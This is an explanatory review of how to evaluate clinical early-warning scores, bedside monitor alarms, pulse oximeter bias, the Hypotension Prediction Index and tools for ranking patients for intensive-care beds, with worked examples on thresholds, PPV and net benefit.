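Edelson and colleagues compared three points-based scores (NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score, MEWS) with three commercial AI scores (eCARTv5, the Epic index and the Rothman Index, which falls as patients get sicker). The same value can mean different things on different scores, so they used the original NEWS as a common reference. For each of the other scores, they found the threshold with the sensitivity closest to that of a NEWS of 5.

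| | AUROC | Threshold | Admissions with an alert | Events caught, by admission | PPV per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 6 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 8.7% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 41 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 6.9% |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 6.3% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 3 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 8.2% |

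NEWS and the Rothman Index have almost the same AUROC, but at these thresholds the Rothman Index flagged a third fewer admissions than NEWS and missed nearly twice as many events. A hospital comparing only their AUROCs would not see this difference. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends reporting sensitivity to show a score's benefit, along with a measure of its burden: the PPV, the number of patients staff must evaluate per event, or the expected rate of alerts.

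eCARTv5 flagged 47,710 fewer admissions than the Epic index and caught 304 more events. Quite apart from some researchers' ties to eCART's vendor, the comparison slightly favoured eCART and the points-based scores, because the team calculated them afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores came from the live systems. Staff often correct or backdate entries, so stored records are cleaner than live ones. Churpek and colleagues measured the effect for eCARTv5 on 162,335 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live. This is far too small to explain eCART's lead over the Epic index, but a similar difference could reverse the order of NEWS and the Rothman Index.

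Raising the threshold also shortens the warning. The Epic index gave a median warning of one hour at a threshold of 54, compared with 31 hours at 41. At thresholds with about the same specificity, NEWS gave eight hours and eCARTv5 gave eleven. The researchers counted a missed event as zero hours, so Epic's one-hour median is low largely because 46% of events never triggered an alert.

Churpek and colleagues also tested eCARTv5 on live data from 205,946 admissions to 21 hospitals in 2023 and 2024. Its AUROC was 0.828, almost as high as on past records, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. But in the study's larger set of past records, an event followed only 9.0% of scores of 93 or more, about half the PPV in the table. The PPV of NEWS was also much lower than in the table, at 5.4%, so the difference probably comes from the patients or the counting method rather than from eCART. Churpek and colleagues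 included every score, which gives more weight to patients with long stays. If a hospital plans for one in six alerts to be correct, the actual proportion could be one in eleven.

### Estimating the workload per shift

Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, estimated how many alerts their model, P-WIN, would issue. P-WIN predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest or unplanned intubation in a children's intensive-care unit with about 100 beds. They replayed 6,929 past admissions as though the model had been running every hour, and after each alert they blocked further alerts about the same child for 12 hours. To warn of 80% of emergencies, the model had to issue 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten per 12-hour shift across the unit.

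The unit already had a simpler, rule-based warning tool that caught 38% of emergencies. When the researchers set P-WIN to catch the same share, the older tool flagged 9.4 admissions for each one it caught in advance, about 1.6 times P-WIN's 6.0. It also produced 0.10 alerts per patient-day against P-WIN's 0.03, more than three times as many before rounding. Counting admissions understates the older tool's extra burden because it ignores repeated false alerts about the same child.

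In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) then ran the model silently in the same unit from January to April 2026. It caught 73% of 99 emergencies at least an hour ahead and produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, close to the workload predicted by the replay. The PPV was 12% per admission but only 4% per alert, so one alert in 25 was followed by an emergency within a day. Clinicians also named high-risk children at twice-daily meetings, and 10% of those warnings were correct. The warnings caught only 23% of emergencies, but clinicians were watching for a wider range of problems than the model covered.

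Both studies average the alert rate across admissions, so a child who stays two days counts as much as one who stays two months. If long-stay patients trigger more alerts per day than others, the average will understate the number of alerts in a shift. A hospital should therefore count the alerts in each shift during silent running and check whether its staff could handle the busiest shifts.

The number of alerts also depends on how often the software calculates the score. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports on scores based on MEWS, calculated from wearable sensor data on surgical wards. Thresholds of 3 and 4, which earlier studies had recommended for wards, gave the most false alarms, and alarm rates rose quickly with shorter time windows. A hospital that moves from occasional to continuous measurements should choose its threshold again.

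Since long stays leave more time for false alarms, *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* suggests dividing the number of false alarms by the hours in which they could occur.

### Silencing repeat alerts

A patient's score may stay above the threshold for hours, so hospitals can block further alerts for a set time, which Handler and colleagues call snoozing. The intensive-care system in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) goes silent for 30 minutes after an alarm. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers in that time, the system resets so that it can warn of a new failure after 25 minutes. P-WIN goes silent for 12 hours because its alerts are meant to help staff prepare during a shift, not to summon them immediately.

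Counting every prediction separately is a poor way to measure the effect of silencing repeat alerts. Handler and colleagues imagine two models that each make ten predictions before every event. One is right five times before each event, so it catches every event. The other is right all ten times before half of the events and never before the rest, so it misses half of them. Both have a sensitivity of 50% per prediction. If the hospital silences the first model after one correct alert per event, its sensitivity per prediction falls to 10%, even though it still catches every event and staff get a fifth as many true alerts.

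Silencing can also hide a real change in a patient. Suppose P-WIN sends an alert at 8 am about a child who is breathing fast, and a nurse finds that the child has settled. At 1 pm the child's blood pressure starts to fall, but the software cannot send another alert until 8 pm. If the child has a cardiac arrest at 4 pm, the evaluation counts the 8 am alert as a success because it came within the previous 24 hours. One solution is to allow a new alert during the silent period if the score rises much further. The hospital should also read the records of patients who deteriorated during a silent period.

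Even a long pause between alerts may allow too many repeats. In the silent test of P-WIN, some children triggered an alert about every 12 hours, as often as the rule allowed, for three days before their first emergency. A nurse who had already answered five of these alerts might well ignore the sixth, even though it is the most likely to count as correct.

### Using more than one threshold

Another option is to set two thresholds, each with a different response. Tweedy and colleagues suggest showing moderate risks on a display or discussing them at team meetings, and interrupting staff only for the highest risks. This makes a low threshold easier for staff to tolerate, provided that someone checks the display.

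*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes an alert system at a hospital in Wigan, England. A model score of 20 performed about as well as a NEWS2 of 7 on the validation data, but the researchers rejected that threshold because it would have produced too many alerts. They chose 50 for an amber alert, which could prompt closer monitoring, and 80 for a red alert, which could prompt an emergency response. In a live test on 2,625 patients, red alerts had a PPV of 60% and a sensitivity of 14%. The figures were 45% and 20% for amber alerts, and 16% and 38% for a NEWS2 of 7 or more.

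Red alerts were right far more often than NEWS2 but missed about six in seven events. The researchers propose using the new alerts alongside NEWS2, which is sensible but does not by itself reduce the workload. Staff would save time only if they could respond less urgently to a high NEWS2 score that came without an amber or red alert, and the study did not test whether that is safe.

The initial results were also based on only 86 events. When the researchers extended the test from January to September 2025, the PPV of red alerts fell to 39% and their sensitivity to 12%. Since the longer period includes the original test, the PPV in the later months was probably below 39%. The model did keep its lead over NEWS2, whose PPV fell to 11%. Although the researchers describe the performance as consistent, staff would notice false red alerts rising from about four in ten to six in ten.

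### Weighing missed events against false alerts

Net benefit combines true and false alerts into one number, using a judgement about how many false alerts a true one is worth. For $N$ scores with $TP$ true alerts and $FP$ false alerts, it is:

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the lowest risk at which the hospital would want an alert. *Endothelin-1 in combination with CRB-65 enhance risk stratification in COVID-19 patients* explains that a threshold of 20% means accepting four false alerts for each true one. At 5%, the hospital accepts nineteen false alerts for each true one. Missed events lower the net benefit because they reduce the number of true alerts.

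For the Epic index, the net benefit per 10,000 scores, measured in true alerts, would be as follows.

| False alerts accepted per true alert | $p_t$ | Threshold 41 | Threshold 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2% | 39 | 23 |
| 19 | 5% | 12 | 18 |
| 9 | 10% | −38 | 9 |
| 4 | 20% | −154 | −13 |

Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero. A hospital that accepts at most nine false alerts per true one would therefore be better off switching the alerts off than using a threshold of 41. Lowering the threshold from 54 to 41 adds 29 true alerts and 683 false ones, which is worthwhile only if the hospital would accept about 24 false alerts for each additional true one.

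Researchers can also use net benefit to compare scores. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* tested a score for emergency departments that takes age and sex into account. At a $p_t$ of 5%, its advantage in net benefit over NEWS was equivalent to identifying 15% more of the patients who died, with no extra false positives.

In the usual version of this analysis, the hospital also sends an alert whenever the predicted risk reaches $p_t$, which works only if the predictions are well calibrated. In the live test of eCARTv5, patients with high scores deteriorated more often than predicted, so an alert set for a predicted risk of 20% could come only once the real risk was higher. The formula also treats all true alerts as equally valuable, whether they come ten minutes or ten hours before the event, and all false alerts as equally harmful, even if one delays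 a visit to somebody who is seriously ill.

The choice of threshold can even depend on whether the figures are for individual scores or whole admissions. Counted by admission, lowering the Epic index threshold from 54 to 41 adds only about 17 false alerts for each additional event caught. A hospital willing to accept 20 would choose 54 from the figures for individual scores and 41 from those for admissions. Before asking nurses how many false alerts they would accept, the hospital should make clear whether it means 20 separate visits or 20 patients, some of whom they will have to visit several times.

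## Testing the alarms of bedside monitors

Bedside monitors involve the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms, but they leave staff much less time. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, whereas a monitor has to sound within seconds if a patient's heart stops. Monitors also depend on raw signals from the patient's body, so a false alarm may come from a wrong reading or a badly chosen limit. A wrong reading can also prevent an alarm when one is needed.

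### From a signal to an alarm

Electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, a signal of about a thousandth of a volt, which the monitor displays as an electrocardiogram (ECG). The software filters out interference from mains electricity and the slow drift caused by the patient's breathing. It then detects each heartbeat by its QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract. The software calculates the heart rate from the time between spikes, and uses the spikes' shape and spacing to help identify the rhythm.

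A monitor can miss real heartbeats or detect false ones. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* points out that if electrodes fall off, the monitor may find no heartbeats, just as it would in asystole, when the heart has stopped. Movement can make the monitor detect beats that aren't there. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) show a recording in which six of the seven ECG leads (views of the heart from different angles) seemed to show a dangerous fast rhythm. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, and the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The hospital's monitors usually displayed only two leads, and the seventh was not one of them.

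A pulse oximeter clips onto the patient's finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and measures how much of each gets through as the blood pulses. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation from the ratio between them.

The monitor compares these readings with upper and lower limits and usually waits a few seconds before sounding an alarm. A longer delay removes more false alarms but postpones the real ones. *From perception to response* (2026) describes a wearable system that sends an alert to nurses' phones only after a reading has been abnormal for at least 14 minutes, then repeats it until somebody acknowledges it. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly rising temperature, but an alert that late would be useless for a cardiac arrest.

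Each alarm also has a priority. On the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, a crisis alarm gave three beeps over and over, a warning gave two, an advisory gave one, and the lowest level was a silent text message. Alarms for the most dangerous rhythms were "latching", meaning they continued until a clinician silenced them.

The international standard for medical alarm systems, IEC 60601-1-8, requires manufacturers to prioritise alarms by how serious the possible harm is and how soon it could happen. A high-priority alarm has a flashing red light and typically a burst of ten tones, while a medium-priority one has a flashing yellow light and three tones. This lets a nurse recognise an emergency on an unfamiliar machine. But the standard does not specify which heart rate should trigger an alarm or limit the number of false alarms, so a monitor can comply even if most of its alarms are false.

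Hospitals can also change many of the manufacturer's settings. The factory setting was a silent message for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which is usually harmless and needs no treatment. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had changed it to a two-beep warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month that Drew and colleagues studied. About 95% of these alarms were false, and none coincided with a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

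### Counting the alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 consecutive patients in UCSF's five adult intensive-care units during March 2013. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers judged whether each of 12,671 alarms for six abnormal rhythms was real. They looked at all seven ECG leads, checked for a pulse in the blood pressure or oxygen signal, and read the patient's record if necessary. When two of them judged the same 300 alarms separately, they agreed on 95%.

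| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

The well-known false-alarm rate of 89% is an average across rhythms that differed widely. Two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were real, so a nurse who had learned to distrust alarms in general would make a serious mistake by distrusting this one. The 89% figure applies only to alarms for these six rhythms, not to all 2.5 million alarms. The researchers judged only alarms that had sounded, so their results cannot show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

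A few patients can also produce a large share of the alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat produced only small spikes in most leads, accounted for 45% of the judged alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the unit's limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of them.

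A real alarm may still need no response. Drew and colleagues found 168 real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, after excluding a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommended drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Hospitals should count false alarms separately from real ones that need no action, because better signal processing can remove only the false ones.

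*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 pulse oximeter alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. The median baby had about nine audible alarms an hour, which would come to just over 200 a day, close to the UCSF figure. Of all the alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of these, but it would also have postponed the warning for every baby whose oxygen stayed low. Some of the alarms may have been short because a nurse came quickly.

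*From perception to response* describes a study of wearable sensors in which 878 of 972 alerts were about technical problems. Reviewers could confirm only 33 of the other 94 as real changes in the patient's condition, or about one in thirty of all alerts.

Reviews often give a range for the share of alarms that are false or unimportant. For example, *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) gives 85% to 99%. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) attributes the same range to a 2013 alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. A hospital's own count is more useful than a range this old, especially since hospitals set their monitors so differently.

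### Does alarm fatigue harm patients?

Alarm fatigue means that staff who hear too many alarms become less sensitive to them, so they respond slowly, silence alarms without checking the patient or stop noticing them. In the best-known case, a patient died in a US hospital in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, but none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

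The Joint Commission also linked poor alarm management to patient deaths and made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. Such reports are good evidence that staff sometimes miss real alarms and that patients die as a result. It is harder to show that staff missed them because of the number of alarms. A unit with very sick patients will have more alarms, more deaths and busier nurses, so a nurse may miss an alarm because she is with another patient rather than because she has stopped noticing alarms.

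*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is little evidence on how closely the number of alarms is related to alarm fatigue, and no agreed way to measure that fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), 70 nurses at a German university hospital filled in a questionnaire on alarm fatigue. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the nurses most bothered by alarms may have left or cut their hours.

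Constant false alarms very plausibly make nurses respond more slowly, and there is little reason to tolerate unnecessary alarms. But a hospital can't assume that halving its alarms will prevent deaths. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns that having fewer alarms is not enough if important signals arrive late or nurses have to watch patients more closely to compensate. A hospital that reduces its alarms should therefore also measure how long staff take to reach patients with real emergencies.

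### Software that silences false alarms

Software can reduce false alarms by checking each alarm against the patient's other signals before it sounds. If the ECG shows no heartbeat but the blood pressure signal still has a regular pulse, the heart has not stopped, and the software can silence the alarm.

The main public test of this idea was a 2015 competition run by the Computing in Cardiology conference and PhysioNet, which shares medical recordings. According to *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, the organisers collected recordings from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, made on monitors from three major manufacturers. Each recording contained one alarm, two ECG leads and at least one signal showing the pulse. Experts labelled the alarms true or false. Competitors got 750 recordings to develop their software, and the organisers kept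 500 from other patients for the final test.

The alarms were for asystole, an extremely slow or fast heart rate, ventricular tachycardia, and ventricular fibrillation or flutter. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* defines asystole, for example, as at least four seconds without a QRS complex, and an extremely slow heart rate as below 40 beats a minute for five beats in a row.

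The competition used this score:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+5FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true alarms that the software lets through, $TN$ the false alarms it silences, $FP$ the false alarms it lets through and $FN$ the true alarms it silences. The factor of 5 makes silencing a true alarm count more heavily than letting a false one through.

Suppose two algorithms process the same 100 alarms, of which 40 are true and 60 false.

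| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms let through | 38 | 40 |
| True alarms silenced | 2 | 0 |
| False alarms silenced | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms let through | 10 | 20 |
| Score | 88/108 = 0.815 | 80/100 = 0.80 |

Algorithm A scores higher, although it silenced two alarms for life-threatening rhythms and B silenced none. In effect, ten fewer false alarms outweigh two missed emergencies in the score. With a factor of 6 instead of 5 the algorithms would tie, and with any higher factor B would win. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of factor, which is a judgement about patients' lives and nurses' time, much like a hospital's choice of how many false alerts to accept for each true one.

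The result also depends on what share of alarms are true. In a unit where only 11% are true, as at UCSF, the same error rates would raise A's score to about 0.83 and lower B's to 0.70, although A would still silence 5% of true alarms. A's lead grows because there are more false alarms to silence, even though each missed emergency is just as dangerous as before. A hospital should look at the number of true alarms silenced as well as the score.

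*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winning software silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones. With 30 more seconds of signal after the alarm, it silenced 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. If those rates applied to the alarms for asystole (a stopped heart) at UCSF, the faster version would have silenced about 467 false alarms and 21 true ones in a month. The slower version would have silenced about 425 false alarms and three true ones, but it would have delayed every alarm it let through by 30 seconds.

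Few hospitals would accept software that silenced 21 asystole alarms a month. They might accept a version that lowers the priority of a doubtful alarm, by still showing it on the screen or sounding it more quietly. The software's mistakes would be less dangerous, but nurses would still have some extra alarms to check.

Research on false rhythm alarms has relied heavily on the same recordings. A 2022 review, *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, identified 28 papers on reducing these alarms, 20 of which came from the competition. Later researchers have applied newer machine-learning methods to its data, including contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing pairs of recordings. Repeated testing on one collection can favour methods that suit its monitors and patients. The collection also includes only cases in which an alarm sounded, so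 it can't be used to test whether software finds emergencies that the monitor missed.

Simpler changes have more evidence from use in hospital units. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cites studies in which software for customising alarm settings, or a package of changes to a unit's routines, reduced alarms or improved nurses' experience. The benefits depend on the patients, the staffing and how well nurses place and maintain the sensors. Before buying software that silences alarms, a hospital could run it alongside its monitors without letting it silence any, and have clinicians examine every true alarm it would have stopped.

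### Pulse oximeters that read too high

Alarm software cannot correct a reading that looks normal but is wrong. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate low oxygen levels, especially in patients with darker skin. *The Silent Saboteur* gives the best-known figures, which Sjoding and colleagues published in 2020. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a blood test found a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

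That study compared patients by race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer in 903 patients in 24 English intensive-care units. They compared 11,018 readings from five oximeter devices with blood samples taken at the same time. The devices were fingertip models that the National Health Service had given people to use at home, so the exact figures may not apply to hospital monitors.

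At the same true saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. This small difference had a large effect on how often the devices missed low oxygen. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin were above 94%, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device. False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin.

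A small shift in the average reading can greatly change how many readings exceed a threshold. Suppose several patients have a true oxygen saturation of 92%, and random error spreads their readings with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If the readings are correct on average, about 21% will be above 94%. If they average 1.5 points too high, about 42% will be.

The usual measure of oximeter accuracy barely registers this difference. It is the accuracy root mean square, which combines the average error with the random spread:

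$$A_{RMS}=\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\text{SD}^2}$$

In the example, it rises only from 2.5 to 2.9 points. Both values are within the 3-point level that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recommends, even though the second group has twice as many missed cases. Martin and colleagues found the same problem in their data. They also note that the current ISO standard requires tests on only ten people and has no requirement for skin tone.

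The cause seems to be mainly optical. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) found in an experiment on pigs that skin pigment made the red-light signal respond less to changes in oxygen. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, trace the bias to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths and suggest using a single wavelength for each colour. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), a pilot study, found that a prototype using lasers gave almost the same readings for dark and light skin. The prototype is not yet approved for clinical use.

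If the lower alarm limit is 90% and a patient's true saturation is 89%, a reading 1.5 percentage points too high keeps the alarm silent. The same reading also enters deterioration scores. In NEWS2, a saturation of 91% adds 3 points and 92% adds only 2, so a small error could keep a patient just below the threshold for an urgent review, and staff could not tell this from the score.

The US regulator, the FDA, has proposed stricter tests for pulse oximeters but has not finalized them. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, also covers oximeters built into bedside monitors. MedTech Dive reports that the draft recommends testing at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The 2013 guidance recommends at least ten people, including two with dark skin. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots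 next year* that finalizing the new guidance is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version would not be binding.

Martin and colleagues think the draft is an improvement but may still be too lenient. It would allow average error to differ by 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones. That is about the largest difference they found, and it was enough to cause many missed cases.

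Manufacturers are working on better sensors. Philips (2026) announced in July that the FDA had cleared a sensor clip whose accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between people with light and dark skin, and that it would be available in some countries later in the year. The result comes from the company's own tests, which lowered people's oxygen levels under controlled conditions. Buyers would also need to know how often the sensor missed low oxygen in each group.

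An intensive-care unit can check its own oximeters without much extra work, because many of its patients already have regular blood tests for oxygen. Staff would record the monitor's reading when they take each sample, then count how often the reading was above the alarm limit while the true value was below it. Separate results for different skin tones would show whether the unit should buy other sensors or change its limits. A higher limit would catch more patients whose oxygen is low but also cause more false alarms.

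### The Hypotension Prediction Index

An alarm that predicts a problem can also look better in a study than at the bedside. The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, uses machine learning to analyse the shape of the arterial blood pressure wave and scores the risk of hypotension (low blood pressure) from 0 to 100. Hypotension is usually defined as a mean pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Clinicians use the index mainly during surgery, but researchers have also tested it in intensive care, often with an alarm threshold of 85.

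According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, sensitivity and specificity in the original validation were both 92% five minutes before hypotension, and 88% and 87% fifteen minutes before. But the developers counted only pressures above 75 mmHg as normal and left out those between 65 and 75, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

In 2022, Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that this selection had made the index look better than it was. Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 70, and 30 of them develop hypotension within five minutes. The study keeps those 30 readings because hypotension follows, but discards the other 70 readings because a pressure of 70 does not count as normal. In the remaining data, a pressure of 70 is always followed by hypotension, so an alarm that sounded at 70 would appear never to be wrong, although in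 an operating theatre it would be wrong 70% of the time.

An algorithm trained on data selected this way can do well just by following the current blood pressure, which the monitor already shows. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (2026), a study of intensive-care patients on kidney support, raises the same possibility.

The maker, Edwards, has accepted part of the criticism. *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024), written by ten researchers including four Edwards employees, acknowledges that the original study left out the uncertain range and that an algorithm's evaluation should reflect real clinical use. It reanalyses data from nine earlier studies using two methods. Keeping the uncertain readings removes the selection problem, but only a direct comparison on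 the same patients can show whether the index is better than an ordinary blood pressure alarm.

Other validations still found high accuracy. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms* tested the index on 305 surgical patients, using readings taken without a line in an artery. The AUROC was 0.93 five minutes before hypotension and 0.84 fifteen minutes before. This decline is consistent with an index that mostly follows current blood pressure, but also with genuine prediction, which usually gets worse further ahead. In *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension*, a threshold of 85 gave a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 79% in 282 patients breathing without a ventilator.

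A sensitivity of 100% is less useful if the alarm comes just before the event. The 2026 study of kidney support cites results from surgical patients in which only 56% of alarms were followed by hypotension, and the warning came only 2.6 minutes before it. The study also notes that consecutive values of the index are almost identical, so counting each one separately can inflate the accuracy figures, as with repeated sepsis scores.

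The trial evidence is mixed. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* cites evidence that using the index reduces hypotension during surgery. But *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* describes a pilot trial in which Maheshwari and colleagues randomly assigned 214 surgical patients to care with or without the index, and the index group did not have less hypotension. The researchers suggested that anaesthetists might have ignored the alerts, or not followed them because the warnings were short or the treatment instructions were complicated. The trial does not rule out a benefit if staff respond to the alerts, but it shows that good accuracy figures do not guarantee one.

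A hospital considering the index could replay its own recordings to compare the index with an ordinary alarm set at, say, 73 mmHg. The hospital should keep readings between 65 and 75 mmHg in the comparison, adjust the two alarms until they sound equally often, and check how many episodes each catches and how early. If the index does no better, the hospital can get the same warning by changing a limit on the monitors it already has.

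## Judging a tool that ranks patients for intensive-care beds

A tool that helps decide who gets an intensive-care bed is much harder to check than a monitor's alarm. Doctors can compare an alarm with the patient's heartbeat or blood pressure, but once a patient has been given or refused a bed, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Hospitals also make several kinds of decisions about beds, and a score that suits one may be useless for another.

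| Decision | Example of a tool or rule | Who decides | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a patient | eCART, whose alerts bring a rapid response nurse to the ward | Intensive-care doctor | How much the patient would gain from the bed |
| Choosing between patients when beds run out | US state plans based on SOFA, the organ-failure score | Triage staff following the plan | Who would gain most, and how long each would need the bed |
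| Moving a patient out to free a bed | Pacmed Critical, Dutch software that predicts readmission or death after intensive care | Intensive-care doctor | How much danger leaving today would add |
| Planning for the next few hours or days | University College London Hospitals' forecast of emergency admissions | Bed manager | How many beds patients will need, and how many will be free |

*ICU Admission Control* (Kim, Chan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the first decision worked in 15 US hospitals. An emergency doctor who thought a patient might need intensive care called an intensivist, a specialist in that care. The two usually negotiated over the patient's needs and the beds available before the intensivist decided whether to admit the patient.

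### Risk and benefit

Suppose one bed is free and two patients on the wards might need it. One is a man with advanced heart failure, and the other is a woman having a severe asthma attack.

| | Risk of death on the ward | Risk of death in intensive care | Benefit of the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with heart failure | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Woman with asthma | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

A model that predicts death ranks the man first because his risk is twice as high as the woman's. But the bed would improve her chance of survival four times as much as his. In 100 such choices, giving the bed to the patient at higher risk would save five lives, while giving it to the other patient would save 20.

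The benefit is the difference between two risks:

$$\text{Benefit}=r_{\text{ward}}-r_{\text{ICU}}$$

Each patient's record can show what happened with an intensive-care bed or without one, but not both. Most models don't cleanly estimate the risk of death in either case, because they learn from outcomes that depended on the care past patients received. If doctors have always sent patients with severe asthma to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 10%, and the model will rate the woman as fairly safe, even though that rating holds only if she gets the bed.

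When beds are scarce, the length of stay matters too. A patient who gains 8 points from two days in intensive care makes better use of the bed than one who gains 20 points from ten days, provided that other patients who would gain as much are waiting.

A high AUROC does not show that a tool gives intensive-care beds to the patients they would help. A model could predict exactly which ward patients will die and still give beds to patients whom intensive care cannot help. Most deterioration scores are meant to prompt a doctor to examine a patient, and high risk is a good reason to do that, but it is a much weaker reason to give that patient a bed ahead of another.

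### Why past transfers are a poor target

Scores such as eCART learn partly from past transfers to intensive care, which depend on free beds and staff decisions as well as illness. In the hospitals that Kim and colleagues studied, the chance of admission to intensive care fell by 53% on average when the unit was unusually full, with a drop at every level of severity. Admission also depended on how many patients had just left the unit, how many emergency patients had just entered it, and how ill the latest of those emergency patients was.

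A model trained on these transfers therefore reflects the hospital's habits as well as its patients' illnesses. If doctors rarely offered beds to people with dementia, the model would give those people low scores. It would also look accurate when tested, as long as doctors kept making the same choices.

One remedy is to count only transfers that the patient clearly needed. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, built a model called F-WIN for the wards of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They counted deaths on the ward, and counted a transfer only if the child died, started breathing support or needed drugs to maintain blood pressure within the next 12 hours. Of 72,419 ward stays, 816 ended in a death or a transfer that met these criteria.

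F-WIN was tested on stays from 2023 and 2024, later than those used to build it. It predicted transfers to intensive care 24 hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.91. At a specificity of 90%, it caught 74% of these transfers, and 7% of its warnings were correct. An earlier children's model had an AUROC of 0.84, but the two figures are not comparable because that model predicted all transfers, while Tweedy and colleagues excluded from their main test children who went to intensive care but did not deteriorate there. Those children are probably the hardest cases to classify. A hospital should ask to see the second analysis, which included them.

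The stricter target, which counts a transfer only if the patient deteriorates afterward, excludes many unnecessary admissions but also some of the most successful ones. If a child goes to intensive care early and good care there keeps her off a ventilator, her transfer doesn't count, even though she may be the kind of patient who gains most from a bed.

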